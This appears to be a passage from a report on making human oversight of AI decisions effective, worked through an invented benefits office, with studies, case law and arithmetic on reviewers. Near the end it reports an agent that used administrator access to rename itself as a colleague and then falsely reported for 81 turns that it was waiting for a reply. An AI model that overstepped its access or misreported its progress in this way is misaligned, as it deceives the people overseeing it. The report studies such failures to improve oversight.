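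Screening programmes can also use AI without dividing the cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's results, and any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps all the judgements independent, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings and gives the conference more cases to discuss.

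A benefits office should be careful about copying MASAI. The saving came from dropping the second reader for most mammograms, which cut readings per woman from about 2.07 to 1.15. An office where only one officer reads each claim has no second reader to drop. If it gave the riskiest 7% of claims to two officers, as MASAI did with mammograms, it would do about 70 more readings a month, though that may still be worthwhile.

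The office would also lack MASAI's safety check. A cancer that screening misses usually produces symptoms, and the cancer registry records it, but a claimant whom the office wrongly refuses may just give up. An office that gives low-risk claims less attention should therefore fully review a random sample of them, or it won't learn what the sorting misses.

### What the AI shows: confidence

The simplest display shows only the AI's answer, which gives the officer no clue about when to doubt it. Many systems can add a confidence figure, which can be judged in two ways. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the AI's record, so that proposals marked 80% are right 80% of the time. It is *sensitive* if it is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. An AI that marked every proposal 90% and was right on 90% of claims would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless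 for choosing which claims to check.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how much sensitivity matters. They showed 110 people short animations of moving dots in four colours and asked which colour was most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer with its confidence, and could then change their own answer. After each of the 100 rounds, they learned the right answer.

Each participant worked with one of five AIs. The researchers measured sensitivity as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

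| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was 11 points less accurate than the others, but people did better with it than with any of the first three. A small gain in accuracy makes the average proposal slightly better but doesn't help the officer identify which ones to doubt. When the AI's confidence is informative, she can use it to see where her own judgement is worth more than the AI's.

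Suppose the benefits office can choose between two AIs. AI X gets 900 of the 1,000 claims right and gives every claim a confidence of 90%. AI Y gets 876 right, but its confidence varies. It gives 800 claims a confidence of 97% and gets 776 of them right, and gives the other 200 a confidence of 50% and gets 100 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the sensitivity is 0.5 for X and about 0.85 for Y. With X, an officer who can't tell good proposals from bad does best by accepting them all, which gives 900 correct decisions. With Y, she can accept the 800 and decide the other 200 herself. She beats X if she gets at least 125 of those right, and if she gets 150 right, the total is 926.

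This works only if the officer is better than the AI on the claims it is unsure about. In Li and Steyvers's theory, too, people who are no better than guessing should always follow the AI, and its confidence makes no difference to the result. Officers may also be unable to judge a claim with a missing payslip, so the office should test them on claims the AI is unsure about.

The effect was probably clearer in the experiment than it would be in practice, because a sensitivity of 0.99 is close to perfect and participants saw the right answer every time, so they could learn what the confidence figures meant. Offices may also rarely have to choose between accuracy and sensitivity. Li and Steyvers examined 102 variants of older open language models on a reading test and found that the more accurate ones usually had more informative confidence too (correlation 0.84).

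To measure sensitivity, an office needs the AI's stated confidence on past claims whose correct outcomes it knows. A supplier can often correct poor calibration by rescaling the confidence figures, but rescaling can't change how the proposals rank, so improving low sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

### What the AI shows: explanations and evidence

An explanation could help an officer by giving her something to check, which a number can't do. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from the AI when it explained its output. But Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues found in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

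In one study, 200 people classified prices online with an AI's help. Some also saw an explanation of how particular features had contributed to each recommendation. The outcome was the number of automation bias errors, coded 1-0-0 earlier.

Explanations were linked to these errors in two opposing ways. They made the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency by itself was associated with fewer errors. But people who saw the AI as transparent also thought it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with more errors. The researchers found no comparable effects on people's willingness to accept correct advice. They varied only whether an explanation appeared, not people's trust in the AI or how they assigned responsibility, so the evidence that these attitudes affected errors is weaker than the evidence that explanations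 made the AI seem more transparent.

The two findings can both be true, partly because they measure different things. The meta-analysis compares average performance with that of people working alone, and an average can rise while people accept more wrong advice. In the invented office, officers follow the AI on 70% of the 120 claims where only it is right, and keep their own answer on half of the 70 where only they are right. If explanations made officers more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, these figures might become 80% and 40%. The pair would then get 780 + 96 + 28 = 904 claims right instead of 899, but officers would follow wrong advice on 42 claims instead of 35.

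That can't be the full answer, because Matschak's participants did not accept more good advice in return. The type of explanation probably matters too. Participants saw an approximation of the model's reasoning, which can be incomplete or misleading. An explanation such as "weekly income of £400, from the payslip on page 6" lets the officer open page 6 and see that the figure is monthly. "Income was the most important factor" sounds just as informed, but she has no way to check it against the file.

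An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to checkable explanations, uncheckable ones or none, and measuring separately how often they follow right and wrong advice. A benefits office can run a small version by adding explanations to half the claims in its reliance test. If officers follow more wrong proposals when they see explanations, a higher overall score is not enough reason to keep the explanations.

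The AI can also show **evidence without an answer**. In the benefits office, it might list the relevant rules, highlight the pages that support or count against the claim, and leave the decision to the officer. Cabitza and colleagues mention several designs in which the AI withholds its advice, but tested none of them in their four studies. The marks in MASAI were close to this design, since they showed suspicious areas and left the radiologist to interpret them.

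This arrangement stops the officer from simply adopting the AI's conclusion, although the choice of pages still influences her. It also loses the benefit of the AI's answer, which is large when the AI is more accurate than she is. It suits claims where finding the right page is the hard part.

### Deliberate friction

*Cognitive forcing* adds a step that makes the user think before she can accept an AI's answer, whereas most software tries to make acceptance easy. The best-known example requires her to give her own answer first. Other versions delay the AI's proposal, or have the AI offer a second opinion only after she has decided.

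The studies of knee scans and heart traces show that requiring people to answer first can lower accuracy when the AI is the stronger partner. A delay is a weaker measure because it gives the officer time to think but no reason to, so she may spend the thirty seconds on something else.

An AI that gives a second opinion only when it disagrees takes up less of an officer's time. It would interrupt the invented office on 190 claims a month, or about twice a day for each officer. It would be right in 63% of those cases, so an officer would be wrong to dismiss it nearly every time. She would also have to remember that the AI's silence doesn't confirm her decision, because it would stay silent on the 30 claims where both are wrong.

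Officers are likely to dislike any of these steps, particularly if they have ten claims to finish that day and the AI is usually right. An officer who dislikes them can defeat their purpose by typing "grant" into the first-answer box before opening the file. If most claims deserve to succeed, her first answers will still look accurate. The signs of this are first answers that she enters within seconds, hardly ever varies, or drops whenever the AI disagrees.

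The office could reduce the work by requiring a first answer only where mistakes do most harm, such as on refusals. But if officers must give one only when the AI proposes a refusal, the requirement reveals the AI's answer. Suppose the AI proposes 250 refusals and 750 grants a month. The office could require first answers on all 250 refusals and on 250 randomly chosen grants. The requirement would then reveal much less, and officers would write 500 first answers instead of 1,000.

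### When people choose their own way of working

All these designs assume that the organisation controls the screen. Someone with an open-ended chatbot can choose the arrangement herself and change it from one task to the next. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe what happened when they gave 244 consultants GPT-4 and a complex business problem. The consultants had to recommend one of a company's brands and write a memo to its chief executive. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI and identified three styles:

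- **Cyborgs** (60%) worked with the AI on every part of the task, challenged its answers and asked it to check its work.
- **Centaurs** (14%) decided what to do and how to do it, and used the AI for selected subtasks.
- **Self-automators** (27%) handed over whole sequences of work and accepted the results with little or no editing.

The names can be misleading, because the cyborgs are the closest match to centaur systems as this report uses the term. Their contributions and the AI's blended together, while the consultants called centaurs kept more of the work separate.

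Centaurs recommended the right brand most often, and both centaurs and cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Some cyborgs questioned a wrong answer but accepted it after the AI confidently defended it. Asking a system to check its own answer is a poor test, because the second answer can repeat the error and support it with better arguments.

The study can't show that the centaur style made people more accurate, because the consultants chose their own styles. Suppose that strong analysts get the answer right 80% of the time in any style and everyone else 50%. If half the centaurs but only a quarter of the cyborgs were strong analysts, the centaurs would score 65% and the cyborgs 57.5%, even though style made no difference. Accuracy could also have affected style, if people who noticed an early mistake by the AI then took back control. There were also only about 34 centaurs.

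An organisation that wants to know which style works better has to assign the styles instead of letting staff choose. The benefits office could pick half of each officer's test claims at random, have her use the AI only for named subtasks on those, and have her converse with it freely on the rest. Until it has run that test, the more useful finding is that over a quarter of these consultants handed over most of the work, although they knew that someone would evaluate it. Giving people a chatbot and telling them to stay in the loop does not determine how they will use it.

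### Choosing an arrangement

Some of the conditions below come from a single study or from the arithmetic above, so an office should test its choice on its own claims.

| Arrangement | Better choice when |
|---|---|
| AI answers first | The AI is clearly more accurate than the officers, and its errors are rarely severe |
| Officer answers first | Officers are at least as accurate as the AI, or the office needs an independent opinion and has time to read the original files |
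| Second officer settles disagreements | Officers settle disputed claims correctly more often than the AI does |
| AI decides which cases get a second reader | Its risk scores sort cases well, and someone checks a sample of the low-risk ones |
| AI shows its confidence | Confidence is clearly lower when the AI is wrong, and officers do better than the AI on those claims |
| AI explains its answer | Officers can check the explanation against the file |
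| AI shows only the evidence | Finding the relevant pages is harder than judging them |
| Extra friction | Mistakes are costly, and officers have time to take the extra step seriously |

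## Making human review of single decisions effective

In most of the arrangements in the last section, an officer accepts or changes the AI's proposal on each claim. As the calculations on synergy showed, her review improves on the AI's proposals only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. That depends on her skill and on the information, time and authority the office gives her.

### When review gains more than it loses

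Let *e* be the AI's error rate. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of its correct proposals that she wrongly changes. Out of all claims, she corrects a share *e* × *d* and spoils a share (1 − *e*) × *f*, so the condition becomes

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose officers in the invented office catch half of the AI's errors (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly change one correct proposal in twenty (*f* = 0.05). The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims if the AI improves and the officers stay the same.

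| AI's error rate (invented) | Errors corrected | Correct proposals spoiled | Net effect of review | Right decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 45 | +5 | 905 |
| 6% | 30 | 47 | −17 | 923 |
| 2% | 10 | 49 | −39 | 941 |

With these officers, review reduces accuracy when the AI's error rate is below *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*), or about 9.1%. At an error rate of 2%, the AI's proposals would have been right on 980 claims if nobody had changed them, more than were right after review. A head of office who looked only at the last column would miss this, because the column shows steady improvement.

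The condition is equivalent to *d* ÷ *f* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. At an error rate of 10%, officers must be more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong proposal as a right one, and at 2%, more than 49 times as likely. The officers in the example are 10 times as likely, so they meet the condition at 10% but not at 2%.

These sums assume that all errors are equally harmful. At 2%, officers spoil 49 claims and correct 10, so review breaks even if a missed error does 4.9 times as much harm as a wrong override. That ratio is plausible only when an officer changes a refusal into a grant, because a wrong refusal can make someone lose their home, while the worst she can do is pay someone who did not qualify. If she changes a correct grant into a refusal, she causes the more serious harm herself.

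Where the law allows automatic grants, the office could therefore review only the proposed refusals. Suppose the AI proposes 250 refusals, including 12 of its 20 errors. Officers with the same two rates would correct 6 wrongful refusals and make about 12 undeserved payments. Review would now prevent about as much harm as it caused if a wrongful refusal were twice as harmful as an undeserved payment. Officers would also have 750 fewer claims to check.

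Another way to choose claims for review is by the AI's uncertainty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only "grant", the letter goes out. If it contains both "grant" and "refuse", an officer decides. That probability is an average over all claims, so the method can still fail for a particular group of claimants.

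A second officer can help or do harm, depending on the rule for combining the two opinions. Suppose two officers judge independently, each with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, and the AI's error rate is 2%:

| Rule (invented figures) | Errors corrected | Correct proposals spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer can override | 10 | 49 | −39 |
| Either of two officers can override | 15 | 96 | −81 |
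| Both officers must agree to override | 5 | 2 | +3 |

Requiring both officers to agree on an override removes nearly all the wrong overrides, and the second officer needs to see only the 59 claims that the first wants to change. But 15 of the AI's 20 errors would still get through, so this rule is a poor choice where missed errors do great harm. The gain would also be smaller with real officers, because they share some misunderstandings.

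### Rare errors are harder to catch

The table with the improving AI kept the detection rate at 50%, which is probably too high. Research on visual search has found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

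The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people supervising a system become less vigilant if it rarely fails in an obvious way. Sterz and colleagues add that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system is reliable. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

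So *d* may fall as the AI improves. If it dropped to 0.3 at an error rate of 2%, officers would correct only 6 claims and spoil 49, and the review would be justified only if a missed error did at least 8.2 times as much harm as a wrong override. But officers who expect few errors may also override less often. If *f* fell to 0.01 at the same time, they would spoil about 10 claims, and the break-even figure would be only 1.6.

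Judging a benefits claim is a different task from finding a tool in a picture, so the office cannot predict either rate from the experiment. It should measure both again whenever it gets a better model. It can also plant known errors in officers' work to give them more to find, as a later section explains.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, an officer needs access to the facts, the ability to judge them, the authority and means to override, enough time, and a motive to use all of these. Sterz and colleagues reduce the requirements to four conditions:

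- *Causal power*: she can change the outcome. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation and about what her intervention would do.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the task.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks.

The framework by Gaube and colleagues, used in an earlier section to separate task and oversight layers, lists five preconditions for effective oversight. To monitor a decision, the reviewer must have the information available, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be capable of doing so, and the situation must make it feasible.

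| The officer needs | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Sign that it is missing (invented office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | Epistemic access | Information availability | She sees only the AI's summary |
| Ability to judge them | Epistemic access | Detection and interpretation | She reads the payslip but misses that the wage is monthly |
| Authority and means to override | Causal power | Capability and feasibility | Every change needs the team leader's approval |
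| Time and attention | Self-control, and indirectly the first two | Detection and feasibility | She approves drafts faster than anyone could read them |
| A motive | Fitting intentions | Willingness, as part of capability | Overrides drop when monthly targets are due |

The two groups share some authors, so their agreement isn't independent support. They differ on three points that affect how an office would use their work.

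Sterz and colleagues treat motive as a separate condition, while Gaube and colleagues place it within capability, alongside skill and permission. Keeping it separate is more useful because an office can train its officers and give them full access without noticing that its targets discourage them from disagreeing.

Sterz and colleagues consider oversight effective if the person meets the four conditions well enough for the context. Gaube and colleagues instead assess it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The four conditions help an office design the reviewer's job, but only the second definition requires the office to check whether the reviewer's work reduces harm. At its most demanding level, that definition also covers the harm that reviewers cause by intervening, which the false-override rate measures.

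The last difference is whether the human in a centaur can also oversee it. Gaube and colleagues allow this, while Sterz and colleagues warn of a role conflict if the overseer also makes decisions with the system. Their example is a manager who has to invite the strongest job candidates and also correct the AI's unfairness to candidates it ranks lower. A benefits officer who must close ten claims a day and protect claimants from wrong refusals has a similar conflict, which is another reason to keep the oversight layer separate.

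The officer catches an error only if all the conditions hold at once, so small weaknesses compound. Suppose the evidence of an error is in front of her in 80% of cases. She recognises the error in 80% of those, has the time and means to act on 80% of the errors she recognises, and is willing to act on 80% of the errors she could act on. She then catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% of errors. Raising any one of these rates to 100% would increase the total only to 51%.

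The easier improvements are for the office to put the original payslip beside the draft and let officers change outcomes without permission. Sterz and colleagues and the EDPS both recommend training in which reviewers see the system fail, so that they get better at recognising errors. The EDPS also recommends that organisations teach reviewers how to handle the most common failures and which kind of error does more harm.

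### Twelve wrong assumptions

Organisations often skip these preparations because they assume a human reviewer will manage without them. The EDPS lists twelve such assumptions and explains why each can be wrong.

| Assumption | Why it can be wrong |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | Real situations vary more. Road signs may be damaged, for example |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a human | It may not recognise them, or may have no way to pass them on |
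| Automation does not influence human judgement | Its suggestions frame the options, and people defer to its apparent expertise |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | If people accept an output because a machine produced it, the result is much the same as automation |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences if they override the system and it proves right |
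| Humans and machines work better together | The combination can have human slowness and bias as well as the machine's inflexibility |
| Reviewers have the means to override | The screen may show too little, or make it hard to intervene in time |
| Explanations improve oversight | They mostly cover routine behaviour, and can create false confidence in unusual cases |
| Oversight makes up for a system's flaws | Errors may be subtle, and relying on reviewers discourages proper testing |
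| Reviewers know what to do | Many organisations never specify when they should intervene |
| Reviewers are able to do it | They may be distracted or overloaded, or have to take over too suddenly |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | Targets and company interests can conflict with protecting people |

The EDPS uses cases to show that each assumption can fail, but the cases don't show how often. An office should check each assumption on the list.

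The assumption about unusual cases is especially risky for a benefits office. The EDPS would want an automated welfare system to alert a human when, for example, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Relying on the AI alone to raise these alerts is less safe, because it may assign high confidence to a wage it has misread. A simple program could compare the AI's income figure with the tax record and send the claim to an officer if they differ widely.

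The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received wrong recommendations with simple, limited explanations, which fits the earlier evidence that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. The EDPS still recommends explainable systems, so its warning is against relying on explanations to expose errors.

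Reviewers may not be able to do the task well enough to check the AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask that operator to check the machine. Her point applies less to claims where the officer knows something that the AI does not, for instance from a phone call.

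### Caseload, quotas and penalties for disagreeing

Poland's job centres show that giving staff formal authority to overrule a computer achieves little if they lack time and support. In 2014 the government introduced a scoring system in almost 350 towns and cities. It used 24 data points, such as age, disability and time out of work, to assign each unemployed person one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for, and job centres offered little to the roughly 30% of people who got the third one. Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's result.

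According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicate that staff overrode just under 1 in 100 results. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that staff had too little training and no clear guidelines on overrides. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

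The override rate limits the detection rate. If the Polish system had been wrong about 10% of people (an assumed figure), clerks who changed 1% of its results could have caught at most a tenth of its errors, even if all their overrides were right. In another case the EDPS describes, an external audit found that Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. With the same assumed error rate, they could have caught at most half of its errors. A high override rate is much weaker evidence about detection, because the overrides may be wrong.

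The clerks' approvals did not mean that they trusted the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why critical staff so rarely overrode the system. They found that policy and organisational factors contributed, and that staff also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

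AlgorithmWatch's account suggests one way clerks could influence a jobseeker's profile without recording an override. Clerks had to match what people said about their main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 preset answers, so they could influence the profile by choosing a different answer. That might help the jobseeker, but anyone who later used the records to evaluate the algorithm would underestimate its errors.

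Quotas can also make review ineffective, even when reviewers have the power to act. Robodebt, an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income welfare recipients reported and issued debt notices when the two differed. The EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without proper review because internal policies and targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

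A benefits office should therefore work out how long a review takes before it sets a target. The invented office has 750 hours a month for 1,000 claims. If reading an original file takes an hour, officers need 250 hours to read the files for all 250 proposed refusals, which leaves 40 minutes for each of the other claims. If the office cut its staff by a third and kept the same rule, only 20 minutes would be left for each. The head of office can then see what would be lost by setting a higher target.

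Small differences in effort affect decisions too. With *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.05 and an AI error rate of 10%, the officers together override 95 proposals a month. If each override requires a 20-minute report and accepting a proposal takes one click, the reports take each officer more than six hours a month. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file such reports may stop overriding. The office can reduce this pressure by keeping the form short and also asking for reasons on a random sample of accepted proposals. Managers should check accepted proposals for mistakes as often as overrides, or officers will learn that agreeing is safer.

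Setting a minimum number of overrides would make things worse. An officer who changed 10% of proposals at random would correct 10 of the AI's 100 errors and spoil 90 of its 900 correct proposals. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may even change outputs in order to feel needed.

Better job design could give officers a reason to look for errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and theories of work, emphasises stimulating tasks, autonomy and a sense that one's contribution matters. Sterz and colleagues take another factor, feedback, from work psychology. The benefits office could easily provide it by telling officers what happened on appeal to the claims they handled.

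Motivation may not be enough if the organisation has other priorities. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A benefits office that praises officers for reducing spending should expect them to put savings ahead of fairness when the AI proposes a doubtful refusal.

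### What the law requires of the reviewer

In Europe, a decision's legal status can depend on whether a human really reviewed it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents.

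The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. A signature alone therefore does not establish that a human took part, and an officer who can see only the AI's summary would struggle to meet the standard.

In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice added a test of influence. It treated a credit score as an automated decision because the bank that received the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The court reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two organisations.

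A claimant could use the same argument against a benefits office whose officers almost always adopt the AI's proposal. It is uncertain how far the argument would succeed, because the case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and the court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. To be cautious, the EDPS recommends that an organisation whose reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it decided alone, though it does not offer this advice as legal interpretation.

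Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Suppliers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
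- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Sterz and colleagues find most of their own conditions in Article 14, but note two gaps. The article has little that corresponds to their condition of fitting intentions, although the Act's penalties give organisations a reason to comply. It also requires reviewers to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input, so an officer could understand a proposed refusal without knowing that it rests on a misread payslip.

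Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An auditor can far more easily check whether two people confirmed a match than whether one officer was aware of automation bias.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more directly. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing or jobs, must comply from January 2027. A decision counts as automated unless a person knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A public benefits office is outside these rules but could use the same definition, because it can collect evidence for each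 part, such as training results or a log of the documents an officer opened.

None of these rules sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-override rate. An office could therefore meet their formal requirements with reviewers who make its decisions worse.

### Green's objection and the case for testing

Ben Green, who reviewed 41 oversight policies in a 2022 survey, objects to such rules for this reason. If people cannot do the oversight that a policy assigns to them, the policy provides no protection and makes a flawed system look acceptable. The Polish government could call its scoring system advisory because clerks could overrule it, though they almost never did. Gaube and colleagues point out that an individual reviewer may then take the blame for failures that designers or managers caused. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone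 relies on them to do so.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but argue against rejecting oversight altogether. They cite studies in which people caught a system's errors, and think clearer conditions would show where oversight can work. Their conditions alone do not answer Green, since an organisation could claim to meet them all, and the better reply is that oversight rules can be made testable.

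*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that reviewers have had training or that a stop button exists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes similar checks, such as whether an operator can take control at any time. In an empirical test, reviewers work with the system while researchers measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

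Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one even if its oversight does not work. Tests measure the oversight itself, but they need specialists, may not carry over to other settings, and may have to be repeated after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing only when a checklist gives an unclear result. That rule would be too lenient for a system like the Polish one, where the clerks plainly had an override function, so an auditor would have had no doubts about that item and no reason to test it. Potential harm to people is a better reason to require a test than an unclear checklist result.

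The benefits office could test its officers on 100 past claims that the AI got wrong and 400 that it got right. If they caught 50 of the errors and wrongly changed 20 of the correct proposals, the true rates would probably be between 40% and 60% for detection and between 3% and 7% for false overrides.

With an AI error rate of 2%, that is precise enough to show that review reduces accuracy. Even at the favourable end of both ranges, officers would correct 12 claims per 1,000 and spoil 29. With an error rate of 10%, the result would be inconclusive, because officers might correct 40 to 60 claims per 1,000 and spoil 27 to 63. At 45 minutes a claim, the test would take 375 hours, half the office's monthly review time. As in the reliance test, so many errors could also make officers more careful than usual.

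Even after a larger test, an office cannot always say which outputs reviewers should have changed. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, which no system can satisfy all at once. Small organisations may also be unable to afford good tests. Both problems are reasons for offices to share methods and results, and they mean that part of Green's objection still holds. Until an office has evidence that its reviewers correct more harm than they cause, it should not count their review as a safeguard when it decides whether the AI is good enough to use.

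## Supervising AI agents that work through many steps

An officer who reviews single decisions gets one proposal per claim and can reject it before it takes effect. Her job changes if the AI acts instead of advising. An AI *agent* is a language model that plans a task and carries it out step by step, using tools such as a browser, a database or an email account.

Suppose the invented benefits office gives its claims to an agent. Each claim takes the agent 40 steps, in which it reads the file, asks for missing documents, looks up tax records, writes to the employer, works out the entitlement and prepares the letter. The officer can wait for the finished claim, which depends on dozens of steps she hasn't read, or she can have the agent ask permission before every step, which produces 40,000 requests a month. At 30 seconds each, the requests would use up 333 of the office's 750 review hours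 before anyone had judged a claim.

More steps also mean more chances for an error. If each step is right 99.5% of the time, errors are unrelated and nobody corrects them, about 82% of 40-step claims (0.995⁴⁰) will be free of errors, and about 180 of the 1,000 claims will contain at least one. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, and many mistakes don't affect the outcome, but an agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still be unreliable over a whole claim.

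### Errors at steps nobody read

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs, mostly of agent teams answering research questions, back to the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The mistake typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run and became apparent only after a further two thirds of the run had passed.

In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but the retries and new plans that followed never fully removed the false belief behind it.

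One agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who read only those reports would have thought Alex was slow to answer.

The same thing could happen in the benefits office. The agent misreads a monthly wage as weekly at step 5 and uses that figure in a calculation at step 12. At step 20 it retrieves a tax record showing about a quarter of the income it used, but doesn't compare the two. The letter it drafts at the end matches its calculation, so the officer would have to open the tax record from step 20 to see the mistake.

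These figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI did the tracing and no human rechecked a sample of its work. In runs that already had human labels, the starting point the AI identified was within one step of the label 59% of the time, although people had made those labels to answer a slightly different question. Wang and colleagues also looked only at failures, so nobody knows how often successful runs contain apparent contradictions that would set off false alarms.

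### An experiment with silent defects

A finished product can also mislead someone who does check it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote code directly into the participant's file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code also had to pass automatic checks before they could move on, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

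The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct result, one silent defect and one visible failure. The silent defect was wrong code that passed the automatic checks. The visible failure was wrong code that failed them and came with a comment explaining the problem.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They were almost as confident when they missed it as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight to describe this mismatch.

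| Oversight | Meaning | How they measured it | Result on silent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How well people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness | Confidence of 4 or 5 in 79% of misses |
| Behavioural | What people visibly did to check | Code they read, tests they ran, questions they asked | Extra checks in 65 of 71 tasks |
| Effective | Whether their checking worked | Defect fixed or not | Fixed in 28 of 71 tasks |

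Most participants therefore did check, but often in ways that could not reveal the defect. The 43 misses happened for these reasons:

- In 6, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone.
- In 23, the extra checks were general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the one that was there.
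- In 5, a test exposed the defect and the participant misread the result.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would miss this error. The error would show up if the code were tested with a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should be zero.

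Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect also takes time, so this doesn't mean that five more minutes would have prevented the misses. When participants succeeded, they also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading. An office that measures diligence by clicks could therefore underrate its most careful reviewers. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

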